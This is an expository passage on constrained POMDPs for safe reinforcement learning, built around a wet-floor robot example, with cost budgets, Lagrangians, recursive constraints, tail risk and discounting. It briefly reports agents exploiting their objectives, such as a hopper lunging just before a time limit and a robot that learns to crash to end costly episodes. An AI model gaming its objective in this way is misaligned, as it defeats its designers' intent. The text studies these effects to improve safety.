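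Hidden instances can make a problem partially observable even if the sensors are perfect. Two halls may look identical even though one has a much slipperier floor. *When to ASK* (2026) makes the general point that different states in different instances can produce the same observation, so the agent can't always tell which instance it is in. This difficulty would disappear if every hall had a number on the wall and the agent had learned what the numbers meant.

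The assumption that the instance stays constant fails if, for example, a floor dries during a long episode. *Ada-Diffuser* (2026) describes models in which the instance changes during an episode according to its own transition probabilities. These models are still POMDPs, but the agent has to account for old observations becoming less informative.

"CMDP" stands for a constrained MDP in most work on safety and a contextual MDP (a family of instances) in most work on generalisation. Similarly, *C-IDS* (2026) uses "CPOMDP" for a contextual POMDP, which need not have any cost or budget.

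Some researchers don't assign probabilities to the instances. *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an "underspecified POMDP", which has a set of instances, and measures the agent's regret on each one. Regret is the best return any policy could get on that instance minus the agent's return. The aim is low regret on every instance, so good results in common halls can't make up for a bad result in a rare one.

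### Why training restarts

The objective and the budget in a constrained POMDP are both averages over episodes, so estimating them takes many draws. Suppose a robot's true probability of crossing a wet floor is 0.12 per episode. After 100 episodes, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.03, so a robot that exactly meets its budget could easily appear to be well over or under it. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 takes about 1,060 episodes. The episodes also have to be separate draws, because a robot that crosses the same floor a thousand times will record a cost of 0 every time or 1 every time, and the designer will learn only about that floor.

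Restarting also frees an agent that has got stuck. In one of the small test environments in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), the agent can push a box into a corner and cannot get it out again. A reset puts the box back. Without resets, one early mistake of this kind could end the useful part of training. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) studies this problem in simulated robot manipulation.

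Even an agent that never gets stuck may see too little of its environment. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated ball to push a cube to one target after another, a task with no natural end. Because the agent needed varied experience to learn, they restarted the task every 50 steps, which was usually enough time to reach one target. They then tested the agent over 1,000 steps.

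Finally, a limit on undiscounted cost means little without a limit on episode length. A robot that collides in 2% of its steps will average 2 collisions in a 100-step episode, which is within a budget of 5, but 20 in a 1,000-step episode, which exceeds it.

### Why the instance changes

None of these reasons requires a new hall. A designer could restart the robot in the same hall indefinitely and get precise estimates of its reward and cost there.

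Suppose the robot trains in only one hall, whose floor is dry. Crossing there has no cost and earns more reward than the detour. The Lagrange multiplier stays at zero because the robot never exceeds its budget. The sensor wrongly reads "wet" in a fifth of the episodes, but crossing is harmless then too, so the robot learns to ignore the sensor and always cross. In the real mixture of halls, always crossing has an expected cost of 0.3 per episode, which exceeds the budget of 0.12. Longer training in the same hall wouldn't help, and testing there wouldn't reveal the problem.

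A robot trained only on a wet floor would have the opposite problem. It could cross in 12% of episodes, but training would not teach it to prefer crossing after a "dry" reading. If it crossed at random, its expected cost in the real mixture would be 0.036, less than a third of the budget, but it would earn only 0.472, compared with 0.829 for the robot that accounts for the mixture and uses its sensor.

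Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) complain in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that much research tests agents in the same environment they were trained in. These policies often do badly after slight changes to the environment, even a different random seed. Testing in the training environment would be an elementary mistake in other branches of machine learning, where researchers keep training and test data separate. Kirk and colleagues describe Procgen, a set of video games with computer-generated levels, as an example of better practice. The standard procedure is to train on 200 fixed levels and test on the full range of levels the program can generate.

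The number of instances needed depends on how rare the hazards are. If 30% of halls have wet floors, a designer who picks five halls at random will get only dry ones about one time in six (0.7⁵). With ten halls, this falls to 3%. But if a hazard occurs in only 1% of instances, a training set of 200 will miss it 13% of the time, and if it occurs in one instance in a thousand, 82% of the time. An agent is less likely to memorise 200 instances than one, but it still can't learn about a hazard that none of them contains.

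Adding training instances can also make the agent perform worse in the instances it trained on. Song found that agents trained on four scenes did better in unseen scenes than agents trained on one, but worse on new routes through their training scenes. Song suspects that the agent gets confused because similar pairs of starts and goals require different paths in different buildings, and suggests that larger models and more data might help.

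### The epistemic POMDP

An agent trained on a limited set of environment instances remains uncertain about the next one. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that this uncertainty makes a task partially observable at test time, even if the agent can see the full state.

"Why Generalization in RL is Difficult: Epistemic POMDPs and Implicit Partial Observability" gives the example of a robotic zookeeper that has to find the otters in each zoo. It can peek through the windows of every enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map that always shows where the otters are. Ordinary training favours the map, because the robot can learn to read every training zoo's map perfectly. But it may misread the map of a new zoo, and if it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, it would do better to peek. The otters' location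 is then hidden from the robot, even though it is on the map, because the robot can't read the map reliably.

Ghosh and colleagues formalize this as the epistemic POMDP ("epistemic" because the uncertainty comes from the agent's limited knowledge). The agent begins with a prior, which assigns a probability to each environment M it might be in. The training data D update this prior to a posterior P(M | D). At the start of each episode, the model draws one M from the posterior and keeps it fixed and hidden until the episode ends. The state is the pair (M, s), and the agent sees only s. Here M is a complete hypothesis about all zoos, including how their maps correspond to their enclosures, rather than a single zoo.

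If the true environment is a sample from the agent's prior, a policy's expected return at test time equals its expected return in the epistemic POMDP. The best policy for unseen instances is therefore the best policy for that POMDP, which generally needs memory. A policy without memory may need to randomise to do as well as it can.

An experiment with pictures of clothing shows why episodes restart in new environment instances. The agent guesses the item in a picture until it is right, losing a point for each wrong guess. A standard learning algorithm trained the agent to give one fixed answer per picture. This is optimal for the training pictures, but when the agent got a new picture wrong, it repeated that answer at every step. An agent that never repeated a wrong guess did equally well in training and better on new pictures.

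Ghosh and colleagues show that the best agent without memory should guess each label with probability proportional to the square root of its posterior probability. If two labels have posterior probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, this agent should guess the more likely one 75% of the time, and it will make 0.6 wrong guesses on average. An agent with memory averages 0.1 wrong guesses because it switches labels after its first mistake.

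That result concerns reward, but the same equation holds for expected cost, which is also an average over environments. Suppose a robot with a broken sensor is told that wet floors are dangerous but not how common they are. It has trained in five halls, all dry. If its prior makes every proportion of wet floors from 0 to 1 equally likely, the probability that the next floor is wet is 1/7, or 0.143. This exceeds the budget of 0.12, so the robot should cross only 84% of the time.

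This robot is still unsafe if 30% of floors are wet. It crosses 84% of the time, so its expected cost is 0.252, more than twice the budget. The equation guarantees only that the robot meets the budget on average over all the proportions its prior allows, and 30% is one of the worse cases given five dry halls. The result is only as reliable as the prior, and there is no obviously correct prior for how unseen buildings differ from familiar ones.

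The robot faces two kinds of uncertainty. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) distinguishes tasks in which the environment is a distribution over instances from epistemic POMDPs, in which there is one true environment and the agent doesn't know what it is. Training in more halls would teach the robot what proportion of floors are wet, but not whether the next floor is wet.

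Agents that learn from images cannot feasibly compute exact posteriors, so Ghosh and colleagues approximate them with a method called LEEP. It trains four policies on different but overlapping samples of the training levels and penalises each policy for departing from a combination of all four. On four Procgen games with 200 training levels each, LEEP clearly beat a standard algorithm on new levels in three games and matched it in the fourth. Ghosh and colleagues call the approximation crude, and the games have no separate safety cost.

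### What a reset takes for granted

Resetting a simulator takes one line of code, but in a building someone has to dry the floor, pick up the robot and put the furniture back. *ENPIRE* (2026) automates resets for real robot arms by having a software agent use the robot's own skills to restore the workspace after each attempt. For delicate tasks, the agent restores the scene only to the start of the hardest phase, such as the moment before the robot inserts a pin. This concentrates practice on that phase, but it also changes the starting distribution, so the average cost over these episodes is not the average cost of the whole task.

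Resets also assume that harm does not carry over between episodes. If the robot cracks a tile, the next episode starts with an intact tile and a fresh budget. A budget of 0.12 per episode allows 1,200 wet crossings in 10,000 training episodes, and an agent that is still learning will probably make more. This is harmless in a simulator but serious if the falls are real. *Assured RL* therefore counts violations over the whole of training. In its experiment, the ordinary agent kept bumping into walls because it sometimes tried random actions, while the agent that permanently discarded actions it found unsafe eventually hit almost none.

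The environments drawn for training also have to resemble those in which the agent will work. With a working sensor, the wet-floor robot's best policy crosses 40% of wet floors, including those the sensor misreads as dry, and just meets the budget if 30% of floors are wet. In a rainy month when half of all floors are wet, its expected cost rises to 0.20, although neither the robot nor any individual hall has become more dangerous. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) represents such a shift as a change in the starting distribution of a single POMDP, with the rest of the model unchanged.

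### True endings and time limits

An episode can end because of an event in the environment or because time ran out. *Gymnasium* (2024), which describes the successor to OpenAI Gym, calls the first "termination" and the second "truncation". There are no further rewards or costs after a termination, whereas a truncation cuts off those that would have followed.

The difference matters because most algorithms learn by bootstrapping: they estimate the value of a state from the reward they have just received plus their current estimate for the next state. Pardo and colleagues set out the rule for tasks that go on indefinitely. If v(s′) is the estimated value of the next state, the target for the update is

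r at a true ending, and r + γ v(s′) at every other step, including a time limit.

The same rule applies to a safety critic, with cost in place of reward. Suppose a robot incurs an average cost of 0.02 per step and γ is 0.99, so its expected discounted cost from any point is 2. If the algorithm treats a time limit as a true ending, it will estimate the future cost as 0.19 when ten steps remain. The critic's input usually doesn't include the number of steps remaining, so it learns some average of the correct value and values that are much too low.

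Sometimes the time limit is part of the task, as in a game that lasts five minutes. The remaining time is then part of the state, and an agent that can't observe it faces a POMDP. Pardo and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between staying put, which earns nothing, and jumping, which earns 1 point but traps the agent, which then loses a point at every later step. An agent that knows the time jumps at the last moment and avoids the penalty. In a simulated hopping task with a limit of 300 steps, their agent learned to throw itself forward just before the end, when it was too late for the fall to affect its return.

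Such a policy would be dangerous in a robot that has to keep going. When Pardo and colleagues trained the hopper on episodes of only 200 steps but bootstrapped at the time limit, it learned to hop for at least a million steps.

### When a violation ends the episode

Many experiments end an episode as soon as the agent does something unsafe. This can make a reckless agent look almost as safe as a careful one. The table compares two robots over episodes of up to 100 steps, assuming that each robot's risk of a collision is the same at every step.

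| Risk of collision per step | Expected collisions if the episode continues | Expected collisions if the first one ends it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0 | 0.63 |
| 10% | 10.0 | 1.00 |

One robot is ten times as dangerous as the other, but if the first collision ends the episode, its recorded cost is only 1.6 times as high. Any robot would meet a budget of 1, because no episode can record more than one collision. Dividing collisions by steps travelled restores the difference, because the more dangerous robot's episodes last only ten steps on average.

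Ending the episode can still be a good way to train. *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (2021) ends episodes at constraint violations because an ideal policy never violates the constraints and so doesn't need to learn what to do afterwards. An agent that collides loses all the reward it could have earned later, but this deters it only if it expects that reward to be positive. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves that an idealised agent will seek its own end if rewards are negative and avoid it if they are positive. Costs act as negative rewards. If a robot has to spend 50 steps near people at a cost of 0.1 each, the total is 5, whereas an immediate crash incurs a cost of 1 and ends the episode, so with a high enough Lagrange multiplier the robot will learn to crash.

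Ending the episode at a violation also means that the agent never practises recovering. *CaT* (2024), a method for walking robots, therefore replaces the certain ending with a probability of ending that grows with the size of the violation. This probability is used only in the learning calculation, where it reduces the agent's expected future reward, and the simulation continues. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also keeps the simulation running and shrinks the weight on future reward exponentially as violations get larger. Under both methods, the experimenter can still count later violations.

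Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?*, tested a simpler change with simulated robots that navigate around obstacles. Usually, a robot's first collision triggers a reset to a new starting position with a new goal. They let the robot collide twice before the reset, so it could retry the same difficult spot, but the learning algorithm still treated each collision as the end of an episode. After 50,000 training steps, the success rate was 96%, compared with 93% under the usual procedure. In an unseen environment, it was 80%, compared with 74%. These are averages over ten training runs, and any collision in the tests counted as a failure. Wang and colleagues call the permitted number of collisions a "collision budget", but it only determines when the simulator resets and doesn't limit expected cost.

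Readers can compare recorded costs only if they know what ended the episodes. Software often determines this without the researcher noticing. Castro found that in Atari games with several lives, ending the episode at each lost life had a large effect on measured performance. Two widely used libraries end episodes this way by default, and two others don't.

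## What a cost budget guarantees and what it does not

The budget in a constrained POMDP limits the expected cost, which is the average over all the ways an episode could go. The wet-floor robot's problem is small enough to solve by hand, so it is easy to see how much harm this limit allows in particular cases.

### Why the best policy may have to randomise

With one sensor reading, the robot has four deterministic policies.

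| Policy | Expected reward | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the detour | 0.4 | 0 |
| Cross only after "dry" | 0.772 | 0.06 |
| Cross only after "wet" | 0.628 | 0.24 |
| Always cross | 1 | 0.3 |

Under the budget of 0.12, the best of these is to cross only after a "dry" reading, but that uses only half the budget. Crossing after every "wet" reading as well would add 0.24, which exceeds the budget. Crossing after a quarter of them, chosen at random, uses the budget exactly and raises the expected reward from 0.772 to 0.829.

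Under a cost constraint, the optimal policy can depend on where episodes start, even when no states are hidden. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) describes a constrained problem with two fully visible states. For almost every starting distribution, the only optimal policy chooses actions at random, with probabilities that depend on that distribution. Without a constraint, there is always a policy that is optimal from every state.

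Randomising lets the agent reach costs between those of its deterministic policies, so it matters less when the agent has finer choices. If the sensor reported dampness on a hundred-point scale, the robot could pick a cut-off that used almost the whole budget, and a coin toss would add very little.

### The price of a unit of cost

The Lagrangian combines the objective and the constraint in one expression. If a policy π has expected discounted reward V_r(π) and expected discounted cost V_c(π), then

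L(π, λ) = V_r(π) − λ (V_c(π) − d),  with λ ≥ 0.

For any policy within the budget, the bracket is zero or negative, so L is at least V_r(π). Whatever λ is, the maximum of L over all policies is therefore at least the best reward that the budget permits. Each λ gives a ceiling on that reward, and the most informative ceiling is the lowest, so the dual problem is to find

min over λ ≥ 0 of max over π of L(π, λ).

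Writing out the expectations gives

L(π, λ) = E[ Σ γᵗ ( r(sₜ, aₜ) − λ c(sₜ, aₜ) ) ] + λd.

The last term doesn't depend on the policy, so for a fixed λ the problem is an ordinary POMDP with reward r − λc, which standard methods can solve.

Suppose the robot crosses with probability p after "dry" and q after "wet". Then

L = 0.4 + 0.12λ + p (0.372 − 0.06λ) + q (0.228 − 0.24λ).

Crossing after "dry" is worthwhile until λ reaches 6.2, and crossing after "wet" only until λ reaches 0.95. Below 0.95 the robot always crosses, and the ceiling falls as λ rises, following 1 − 0.18λ. Between 0.95 and 6.2 it crosses only after "dry", and the ceiling rises with λ, following 0.772 + 0.06λ. The ceiling is lowest at λ = 0.95, where it equals 0.829, exactly what the randomised policy earns.

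With a penalty of 0.95 per unit of cost, crossing and taking the detour are equally good after a "wet" reading. Crossing earns 0.6 more reward, but its expected cost of 0.632 brings a penalty of 0.6. The penalty rate also shows how much reward a looser budget would add. Raising the budget from 0.12 to 0.13 would increase the reward by 0.0095.

As with the broken sensor, the Lagrange multiplier alone doesn't determine the policy, since at 0.95 all values of q are equally good. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) shows that a policy is optimal if it meets the constraint and maximises the reward minus the multiplier times the cost, and if the multiplier is zero whenever some of the budget is left over. The proof is for long-run averages in a fully observable MDP, but the conditions have the same form here, and only q = 0.25 satisfies them.

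This causes trouble in training. If the algorithm found the best policy for each λ it tried, the robot would always cross when λ was slightly below 0.95, at a cost of 0.3, and would cross only after "dry" when λ was slightly above, at a cost of 0.06. The average cost over many updates could settle at the budget of 0.12 while the policy the designer saved had a cost of 0.3, two and a half times the budget.

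### What the average hides

The optimal policy spends its budget very unevenly.

| Situation | How often it occurs | Probability of crossing | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor dry | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Floor wet | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Reading "dry" | 0.62 | 1 | 0.097 |
| Reading "wet" | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.158 |

The expected cost averages 0.12 over the two floor conditions, and also over the two readings. But in a building whose floor is always wet, the robot would make 40 wet crossings per 100 episodes, and the constraint would still be met because the 70% of buildings with dry floors offset them in the average. After a "wet" reading, the expected cost is above the budget even before the robot draws its random number. If the draw results in a crossing, the expected cost is 0.632.

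The designer could require an expected cost of at most 0.12 on every floor, including the worst, as Isom and colleagues do with their starting states. The robot can't see which floor it is on, so it would have to cross less often everywhere. Its best policy would be to cross after 60% of "dry" readings and never after "wet", for a reward of 0.623, which is a quarter less than without this requirement.

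### Plans that break their own budget later

Most methods for solving MDPs depend on Bellman's principle that, whatever state an optimal plan leads to, the rest of the plan is optimal from there. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) shows that this principle can fail in constrained POMDPs.

Ho and colleagues give the example of a rover in a cave with two tunnels. Tunnel A offers more reward but has rocks with probability 0.5, and driving over rocks costs 10. The budget is 5. Before choosing a tunnel, the rover gets an observation of tunnel A that is right 80% of the time. The expected cost of tunnel A is 8 after a "rocky" observation and 2 after a "clear" one. These average 5, which meets the budget, so the optimal plan enters tunnel A whatever the rover observes. Half the time, the rover therefore enters tunnel A after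 an observation that raises its expected cost to 8, even though the other tunnel is safer. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction".

If the rover replans after a "rocky" observation, having spent none of its budget of 5, it abandons the original plan. In a simplified version of the problem, the original plan earns 12 and taking the other route from the start earns 10. A rover that starts on the original plan and then replans does worse than either.

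Whether the original plan is a mistake depends on what the budget is for. If a company has a thousand rovers and wants to limit its total bill for wheels, it should accept damage where it brings the most reward, as the plan does. A company with only one rover has no other missions to offset the damage.

Chong and colleagues analyse a similar conflict that Moshe Haviv found in 1996 in a fully observable problem. The agent may spend at most 12.5% of its time in bad states, and it has an equal chance of ending up in either of two regions. In the first, it spends 20% of its time in bad states whatever it does. In the second, it can earn $10 a step with little risk, or $20 a step with 10% of its time in bad states. The $20 option would bring the average to 15%, so the optimal plan avoids it. An agent that started in the second region with the same limit would take the $20. Replanning on reaching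 that region therefore makes the agent exceed the original limit, whereas in the cave replanning makes the rover more cautious.

Chong and colleagues show that the rest of the plan is still optimal if the Lagrange multiplier stays the same and the limit changes to what the other branches leave unused. In Haviv's problem, the new limit is 5% once the agent reaches the second region. For the wet-floor robot, the "dry" branch uses 0.06 of the 0.12 budget. Dividing the remaining 0.06 by the 0.38 probability of a "wet" reading gives a limit of 0.158 after that reading. If the robot instead reset its limit to 0.12 after each reading, it would cross after 19% of "wet" readings and earn 0.815, slightly less than the optimum.

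Chong and colleagues doubt that this would satisfy Haviv, because the new limit depends on branches that can no longer happen. Researchers who study risk call the property he wants time consistency. *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (2026) defines it as the requirement that if two plans have the same cost now and one is at least as safe from the next step on, that plan must also be at least as safe today. Risk measures with this property must be built recursively, one step at a time. *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2015) uses such a measure to solve Haviv's problem.

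### Budgets that hold after every history

Ho and colleagues keep expected cost but apply the limit at every point in the plan. Their recursively constrained POMDP requires, for every history h that the policy can reach at step t,

W(h) + γᵗ V_c(b) ≤ d.

W(h) is the discounted expected cost of the actions so far, each calculated from the agent's belief when it acted, and V_c(b) is the expected cost from the current belief b onwards. Equivalently, the agent carries a remaining budget that starts at d and changes after each action a to

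(remaining budget − c(b, a)) / γ.

Dividing by γ restates the budget in the units of the next step. The agent subtracts expected costs, so it doesn't need to observe the real ones. Bellman's principle then holds again if the agent treats its belief and remaining budget together as its state.

For the wet-floor robot, this rules out crossing after a "wet" reading, even with a tiny probability. Once the robot has decided to cross, its history includes that decision, and the expected cost of 0.632 exceeds 0.12. Its best policy is to cross only after a "dry" reading, which earns 0.772, about 7% less than under the ordinary budget.

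The same reasoning shows why these problems have a deterministic optimal policy whenever some policy meets the constraints. If a policy chooses at random between two actions, each action leads to its own histories, and each must stay within the limit by itself. The agent can therefore always pick the action that yields more reward and still meet the constraints.

Ho and colleagues tested ARCS, a planning algorithm for the new problem, against CGCP, a near-optimal planner for ordinary constrained POMDPs. They ran each policy 1,000 times, and the remaining budget never fell below zero in the ARCS runs.

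| Problem | Budget | CGCP, runs over budget | CGCP, reward | ARCS, reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified cave | 5 | 51% | 12.00 | 10.00 |
| Listen for a tiger, then open a door | 3 | 75% | −1.69 | −5.75 |
| Collect rock samples, small grid | 1 | 51% | 10.43 | 6.52 |
| Collect rock samples, medium grid | 1 | 41% | 11.98 | 11.77 |
| Collect rock samples, large grid | 1 | 36% | 10.78 | 6.61 |
| Three tunnels | 1 | 50% | 1.61 | 1.03 |

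On the problems with positive rewards, the stricter rule reduced the reward by between 2% and 39%. Some of that loss is due to the algorithm rather than the stricter rule. When Ho and colleagues raised the budget to 1,000, high enough to have no effect, ARCS still did much worse than an unconstrained planner on the tiger problem (−1.4 against 1.93). On the medium grid, ARCS had reached 15.3 after 1,000 seconds, compared with 24.0 for the unconstrained planner. The percentages for CGCP also need careful interpretation, because they count breaches of a rule that CGCP was not designed to follow.

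Replanning with CGCP after every step stayed within budget in the simplified cave, but the reward fell from 12.00 to 6.12. On the small grid, the reward fell from 10.43 to 1.68, and 78% of runs still went over budget.

Stocco, Chundi and colleagues (2024) tried a milder remedy in *Addressing Myopic Constrained POMDP Planning with Recursive Dual Ascent*. Their planner gives each history its own penalty weight on cost and adjusts it to the budget remaining after that history. On a tiger problem with a budget of 0.9, a planner with one weight for all histories had an average cost of only 0.66, but 59 of 100 runs exceeded the budget. Separate weights reduced that to 27 runs, but the reward fell from −4.83 to −16.17. Separate weights made no clear difference on a carbon storage problem that allowed no cost, where 8 of 10 runs broke the limit with one weight and 9 of 10 with separate weights.

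### Other safety requirements

All of these limits still concern expected cost. Suppose one robot bumps into something once in every episode, and another has no collisions in nine episodes out of ten and ten collisions in the other. Both have an expected cost of 1. The second robot does better under a limit on the probability of any collision, and the first does better under a limit on the worst episodes.

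In the table, C is the total cost of an episode, and a violation is a step whose cost exceeds some threshold.

| Requirement | Formula | Suitable for | How to turn it into an expected-cost budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | E[C] ≤ d | wear, energy, delays | none needed |
| Probability per episode | P(at least one violation) ≤ δ | crashes, where the first one matters most | add a "has already violated" flag to the state, charge 1 for the first violation only, and set the budget to δ |
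| Tail risk | average of C over the worst fraction α of episodes ≤ d | rare but very costly episodes | add the accumulated cost to the state and charge the excess over a threshold at the end |
| Cap on each episode | P(C ≤ b) = 1 | a battery, a total radiation dose | add the accumulated cost to the state, charge 1 for exceeding b, and set the budget to zero |
| Never violate | no violation at any step, with probability 1 | a minimum distance from people, a maximum single drug dose | charge 1 for each violation and set the budget to zero |

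These conversions assume no discounting, though the two with a zero budget also work with discounting. In a POMDP, the conversions remain valid even if the agent never observes its cost, because the additions to the state may be hidden from it. But an agent that doesn't know how much cost it has incurred can't adapt to it, and will usually have to be more cautious.

To limit the probability of a violation, many researchers use a simpler constraint, a budget on the expected number of violations. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) explains that the probability of at least one violation can't exceed this expected number. A budget of δ therefore keeps the probability at or below δ, but it may be far too strict. If a robot that enters a danger zone typically stays there for ten steps, each counted as a violation, the budget limits the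 probability of entering to about δ/10.

Practitioners may still prefer the substitute because it is easier to learn from. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that constraining the probability directly tended to stall learning in experiments with a humanoid robot and a drone. They suspect the signal is too sparse, since each episode yields only a single yes or no. They instead used a cost at each step, which also rises slightly as the robot nears the edge of the safe region.

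The usual measure of tail risk, conditional value at risk (CVaR), is the average cost of the worst fraction α of episodes. It equals the minimum, over all thresholds u, of

u + E[ max(C − u, 0) ] / α.

For a fixed threshold u, the only uncertain part is the expected excess over u, so the designer can solve an expected-cost problem for each of several values of u and keep the best result. For the wet-floor robot, the worst 20% of episodes under the optimal policy include all the wet crossings and have an average cost of 0.12/0.2 = 0.6.

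A cap on damage in each episode can allow as much average reward as a limit on expected damage. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives an example in which the agent can repeat an action that brings 1 unit of reward and 1 of damage, or stop. With a cap of 5, the agent takes the action five times and stops. With an expected limit of 5, the paper's optimal policy repeats the action with probability 5/6 each time. Both earn 5 on average, but the random policy does at least 10 units of damage in 16% of episodes. Unlike the random policy, the capped one requires the agent to keep count of the damage.

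Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, found a similar difference in a simulated driving task with a budget of 25. They trained two agents that both received their accumulated cost as an input. One limited its average cost. It met the budget, averaging 24.4, but exceeded 25 in 36.4% of episodes, with an average cost of 46.0 in those episodes. The other limited the expected excess over 25. It exceeded 25 in only 9.4% of episodes, and its return was slightly lower, at 33.3 compared with 34.0. In principle, the second constraint caps the cost of every episode at 25, because an excess can't be negative and so averages zero only if it never occurs. Some episodes still went over because the training allows a small tolerance and learning is imperfect.

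A requirement never to violate the constraint is much harder to satisfy when the state is hidden. Whatever the sensor reads, there is some chance that the floor is wet, so the robot could never cross and would earn 0.4. Ho and colleagues consider worst-case limits too conservative for POMDPs for this reason. The requirement makes more sense where the agent can be certain that some useful actions are safe, because a shield can then block the rest. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) mentions another approach, where any violation leads to a permanent failure state with a heavy penalty. The penalty discourages violations but does not prevent them, and the designer again has to choose its size.

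### Discounted and undiscounted budgets

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a violation at step 500 has a weight of 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.0066. If a crash has a cost of 1, a robot that is certain to crash at step 211 meets a discounted budget of 0.12, since 0.99²¹¹ is just under 0.12. Without discounting, the cost of the same crash is more than eight times the budget. A discounted limit is appropriate if the run really has a 0.01 probability of stopping at each step, but it is a poor way to limit accidents over a long shift.

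Discounting is popular partly because it suits the algorithms. Wachi and colleagues point out that reward and cost can be combined into a single signal, as in the Lagrangian above, only if they have the same discount factor. With different factors, r − λc is no longer the reward of an ordinary discounted problem.

Under recursive constraints, an agent that has incurred no cost divides its remaining budget by γ at every step, so a budget of 0.12 grows to 18 after 500 safe steps. After 670 safe steps, the budget exceeds 100, which is the most cost any policy could incur from then on, so the constraint no longer restricts the agent.

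Discounting also weakens limits on the probability of a violation. Mestres and colleagues prove that, for an intended limit δ, their discounted cost budget keeps this probability below δ multiplied by the average of γ⁻ᵏ over the steps k of the episode. For 500 steps and γ = 0.99, that factor is about 30, so a limit of 1% guarantees only that the probability stays below about 30%. Dividing δ by the same factor restores the intended guarantee but makes the constraint more conservative.

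Moghimi and Ávila Pires compared discounted and undiscounted tracking of accumulated cost, and the undiscounted tracker worked much better. They say this is likely because the benchmark measures undiscounted cost, and because a discounted tracker inflates early costs, so the agent has to learn to handle a much wider range of values. At γ = 0.99, one unit of cost at the start would count as 152 after 500 steps.

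### Safety during training

A constrained POMDP defines which final policies are acceptable, but it doesn't limit the cost of training episodes. Hogewind and colleagues note that every interaction before the agent reaches a safe policy can cause harm.

*Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) considers the strictest alternative, in which the constraints must hold with probability 1 even during training. It mentions planetary exploration and healthcare as possible uses. An agent can't achieve this without prior knowledge, such as a partial model or a set of actions known to be safe. Without such knowledge, a robot can only learn that wet floors are dangerous by crossing one.

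Mestres and colleagues aim for something in between, keeping every policy the agent uses during training close to the limit. Their algorithm estimates the constraint from a batch of N episodes, then changes the policy in the direction that best improves the reward without weakening safety too much. If the initial policy is safe, the expected violation stays below a margin with high probability throughout training. If the initial policy is unsafe, the violation shrinks towards that margin. The margin is any systematic error in the estimates plus a sampling error that vanishes as N grows.

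This guarantee has limits even in theory. It concerns averages, so individual training episodes can still be unsafe, and the probability that it fails grows in proportion to the number of updates. The required N grows slightly faster than the number of parameters in the policy, so it is very large for a neural network. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments met neither this condition nor the one on step size, so the good results don't confirm the theorem.

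One study trained a humanoid robot to walk, squat and crawl, and a drone to avoid obstacles, using policies that acted on observations instead of the full state. Its constrained agents violated the limits in far fewer training episodes than agents trained with PPO, a standard algorithm without a constraint. On the squatting task, the study's method was also safer than PPO with a Lagrange multiplier and earned almost the same reward. PPO with a fixed penalty did about as well as the study's method, but only with the right penalty, which varied greatly from task to task. All training took place in simulation, with five runs per method, and the real robots only ran the finished policies.

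## Planning and shielding when a model is available

A designer who knows the transition probabilities P, the observation model Z, the reward r and the cost c can calculate a policy's expected reward and cost before the agent acts. But there are usually far too many policies to compare, so most planners approximate.

### Why exact planning is out of reach

If the agent can see the state and there are finitely many states, a constrained problem is fairly easy. Altman's book turns it into a linear program, a type of optimisation problem for which fast solvers exist. The unknowns are y(s, a), the expected discounted number of times the agent takes action a in state s. The solver has to

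maximise Σ r(s, a) y(s, a)  subject to  Σ c(s, a) y(s, a) ≤ d.

The total visits to each state must also equal the probability of starting there plus the discounted expected arrivals from all states. The best policy then takes action a in state s with probability y(s, a) divided by the total for that state.

The same program works for a POMDP if beliefs replace states. The wet-floor robot has only two possible beliefs when it chooses, one after each reading. The solution assigns 0.62 to crossing after "dry", 0.095 to crossing after "wet" and 0.285 to taking the detour after "wet". A "wet" reading has probability 0.38, so the robot crosses after 0.095/0.38 = 25% of "wet" readings, as before.

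The number of beliefs can grow exponentially with the length of the task. With four actions and ten observations, each history has 40 possible continuations at every step, so there are more than 10¹⁶ histories after ten steps, and each may produce a different belief. Discounting limits how far ahead a planner has to look, but not enough to help. If γ is 0.99 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the planner has to look 459 steps ahead before the remaining rewards are worth less than 1, out of a possible total of 100.

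Solving a POMDP is PSPACE-complete even for a limited number of steps. This makes it at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and nobody knows an efficient method. For tasks without a fixed end, finding an optimal policy is undecidable in general, so no algorithm can solve every case. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* that this holds even when the entire model is known.

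### Planning before the episode starts

Dynamic programming builds long plans out of short ones. A plan with k steps left specifies an action a and, for each observation o that may follow, a plan with k − 1 steps left. If αₒ(s′) is the expected reward of the shorter plan from state s′, the expected reward of the longer plan from state s is

α(s) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Z(o | s′) αₒ(s′),

where the sum runs over next states and observations. The same equation with c in place of r gives the expected cost. To evaluate a plan at a belief, the planner averages these numbers over the possible states.

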